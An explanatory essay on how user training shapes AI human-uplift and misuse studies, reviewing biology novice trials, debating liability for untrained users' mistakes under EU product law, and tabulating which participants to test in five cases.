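Determined people can also train themselves. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One expected complete beginners to benefit little "just because they don't know how to use the tool", but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that studies don't distinguish between how well people use AI now and how well they will use it a few years after a model's launch. Users' future skill is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download,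 because the developer can't withdraw them once users improve.

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals. They also can't ethically have participants carry out a real attack, a constraint that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses too. Participants therefore work on a safer substitute and probably care less about succeeding than an attacker would. Researchers can partly make up for this by giving them plenty of time, paying them for success and teaching them to use the AI well.

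### What human uplift studies have found

In a **human uplift study**, researchers compare how well people do a task with AI versus with existing tools, such as internet search. Safety researchers use these studies to test whether a model would make people more capable of causing harm. The word "uplift" suggests that AI helps, which isn't always true, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

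Many earlier studies were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild benefit, and a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people.

Two more recent studies tested novices on biology tasks that could be relevant to both research and misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had people work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people questions and problems to solve on a computer.

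| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang, Knight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 people with little biology experience |
| **Time** | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| **AI training** | Four hours for everyone, before random assignment | No lesson in the methods section, but some participants had experience with prompting or testing AI |
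| **Comparison group** | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| **Main result** | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without it | Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it |
| **Stated limits** | Too few people succeeded to detect moderate effects, and the result isn't a worst-case estimate | Digital tasks only, and participants knew whether they had AI |

In Hong and colleagues' trained-user study, the comparison group also took the lesson, so the study measured what AI added for trained people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, suggests this design, partly because a lesson could also teach the AI group something about the subject. Hong and colleagues also kept examples from the study's tasks out of the lesson.

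The trial's result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

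The data don't show that more than four hours of training would have helped. On the one task with enough successes to compare, people who used the AI more didn't do significantly better, and previous experience with language models made no clear difference to how much the AI helped. Four hours may still have been too little, since 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

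*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later analysed participants' chats and found that the AI had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, and they handled poorly written prompts much better. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models. If models keep getting better at handling bad prompts, training users in prompting may also make less difference to the results of misuse tests.

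In a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, accuracy was about 3.5 times as high with AI as without it. The researchers describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The models often did better alone than with a person, so more skilled users might have gained more. On one set of questions, a model alone scored 0.49 out of 1, while people with AI scored 0.25.

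Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better in this study. This complicates the advice to train people before a misuse test, because a lesson about doubting AI could make them less capable. The lesson should teach how to get good answers and when to accept them, since an attacker would want to learn those skills.

The larger gain came from the study that had no AI lesson in its methods section. But the studies also used very different tasks, answering questions on a computer and working by hand in a laboratory, so this doesn't suggest that training is useless. Neither team randomly assigned training, so neither can say how much it changes the benefit of AI.

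Developers still run much smaller trials before a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which ten novices used the new model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3, to plan a dangerous project. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The developer concludes that neither model offers novices material help. But one of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so a 95% confidence interval for the share of novices who would do so extends to about 45%. The trial also compared the models with each other instead of with the internet alone, and it didn't test skilled users.

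Most of the researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants should have AI training or already be familiar with the tools when the aim is to measure the most that people could do with a model. That seems right, because a random sample may contain nobody with exceptional skill. If one person in 500 has it, a random sample of 77 people has only about a 14% chance of including one. Researchers who are worried about such people need to recruit them deliberately.

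### Who is responsible for an untrained user's mistakes?

When a chatbot does badly with untrained users, its maker can argue that they used it wrongly. Critics reply that the maker should have expected those mistakes.

European product law gives the critics some support. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), a safe consumer product presents little or no risk "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". According to a European Parliament summary, assessors should also consider who will use the product, particularly vulnerable people such as children and older people. Typing "bad headache" and leaving out the stiff neck is an easily foreseeable mistake. Safety specialists often call this "foreseeable misuse", although the person means no harm.

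The EU has also updated its rules on compensation for defective products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive, reproduced by Lexaris, treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes help for claimants when an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

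It is less clear how these rules apply to a chatbot's bad advice. The directive covers software but doesn't count information as a product, so a court might have to decide whether a wrong answer is a software defect or just information.

Critics can also appeal to the safety-engineering order of preference that the FDA follows, which puts design changes first and warnings and training last.

Defenders of training reply that powerful tools often take skill to use. Nobody would judge a chainsaw only by how well people cut wood on their first attempt. Testing only untrained users can make a useful product look worthless, as it would have with the law students who gained from AI only after a ten-minute lesson. And if a short lesson would prevent most of the harm, a regulator who sees only results from untrained users might restrict a product that could help many people.

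The critics answer that chainsaws have guards and chain brakes as well as manuals, and that a lesson helps only those who take it. Suppose a lesson prevents 60% of harmful mistakes among people who take it, and 12% of users do, about the share of employed Americans in Pew's survey who had taken a class or training in using AI. If those users were typical, the lesson would prevent about 7% of all harmful mistakes. A design change that prevented 20% of everyone's harmful mistakes would prevent nearly three times as many.

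Defenders of training users first can fairly respond that design changes have drawbacks too. A chatbot that asks everyone with a headache a long series of questions may drive people away or send too many of them to hospital. A test with untrained users may also show that people fail without showing why. If teaching users to list their symptoms helps, designers learn that the chatbot should probably ask for them.

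Neither side's view of blame settles whom to test. A woman who leaves out a symptom may be partly responsible for the AI's bad advice, but she still goes untreated, and a health agency counting injuries has to include her. For consumer products, the critics have the better argument, because a company can't rely on training it doesn't provide. The defenders' argument is stronger when somebody can enforce the training, such as a hospital that won't give nurses a login until they finish the course.

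A company that wants its product to look good may prefer to test trained people when it measures benefits and untrained people when it measures the risk of misuse. This choice is defensible only if the benefits will mostly go to trained users and no skilled person is likely to attempt the harm, and neither assumption is plausible for a public chatbot.

### Choosing participants in five cases

In the table below, "both groups" means trained and untrained people who use the AI. To measure what the AI adds, researchers also need a comparison group without AI for each. Measuring the difference training makes can take many times more participants than measuring the effect of AI alone.

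| Case | Users to test | Are both groups needed? | What to report about instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer chatbot** | Ordinary users with no added lesson, including enough of the least prepared | Not to measure current harm, but yes if the maker proposes a lesson as the remedy | Built-in warnings and tutorials, earlier AI courses and AI experience |
| **Hospital tool with mandatory training** | Staff who have taken the real course, after a realistic delay | Only to find out whether the course works | Content, length, time since the course, and whether anyone can skip it |
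| **Workplace rollout with optional training** | All staff who will get the tool, including those who decline the course | Yes, if the employer wants to know whether to offer or require the course | Numbers offered, starting and finishing the course, and what it covered |
| **Product used by minors** | Minors of the ages likely to use it, without a lesson unless they will normally get one | Only if schools or the maker may provide a lesson | Who taught it, to which ages, and any help from adults during the study |
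| **Misuse assessment** | People with the attacker's knowledge of the subject and strong AI skills | Not for a cautious estimate, but an untrained group can show how much skill matters | Training for the AI and comparison groups, earlier AI experience, and whether safeguards were on |

The hospital case follows the FDA's rule that participants' training should match real users' training. To test whether the course works, researchers need some staff to use the tool without taking the course. That could endanger patients, so this test should use simulated cases.

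When workplace training is optional, employees who choose it may differ from those who don't. The employer can account for this by first offering places to a random half of the staff, then comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't.

Adults are a poor substitute for minors in these tests, particularly when the possible harm is to learning. An adult who lets AI do arithmetic may lose the skill, while a child may never acquire it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) therefore calls for testing people who are still acquiring the ability, instead of extrapolating from adults. Researchers who put errors into a chatbot's answers should take extra care to correct them afterwards when the participants are children, who may be less likely to find out the truth elsewhere.

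Researchers assessing misuse can specify other attacker characteristics from Zhang's list, such as money, time and whether the person works alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reporting participants' expertise in biology and their training or experience with the AI. Readers need both to tell whether a "novice" lacks skill in biology, in using AI, or in both.

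One product can belong in several rows. Adults, teenagers and would-be attackers can all use the same general chatbot, so its developer may need a separate study for each group. Untrained adults are right for the first study, but they would be too old for the one on teenagers and probably not skilled enough for the one on attackers.
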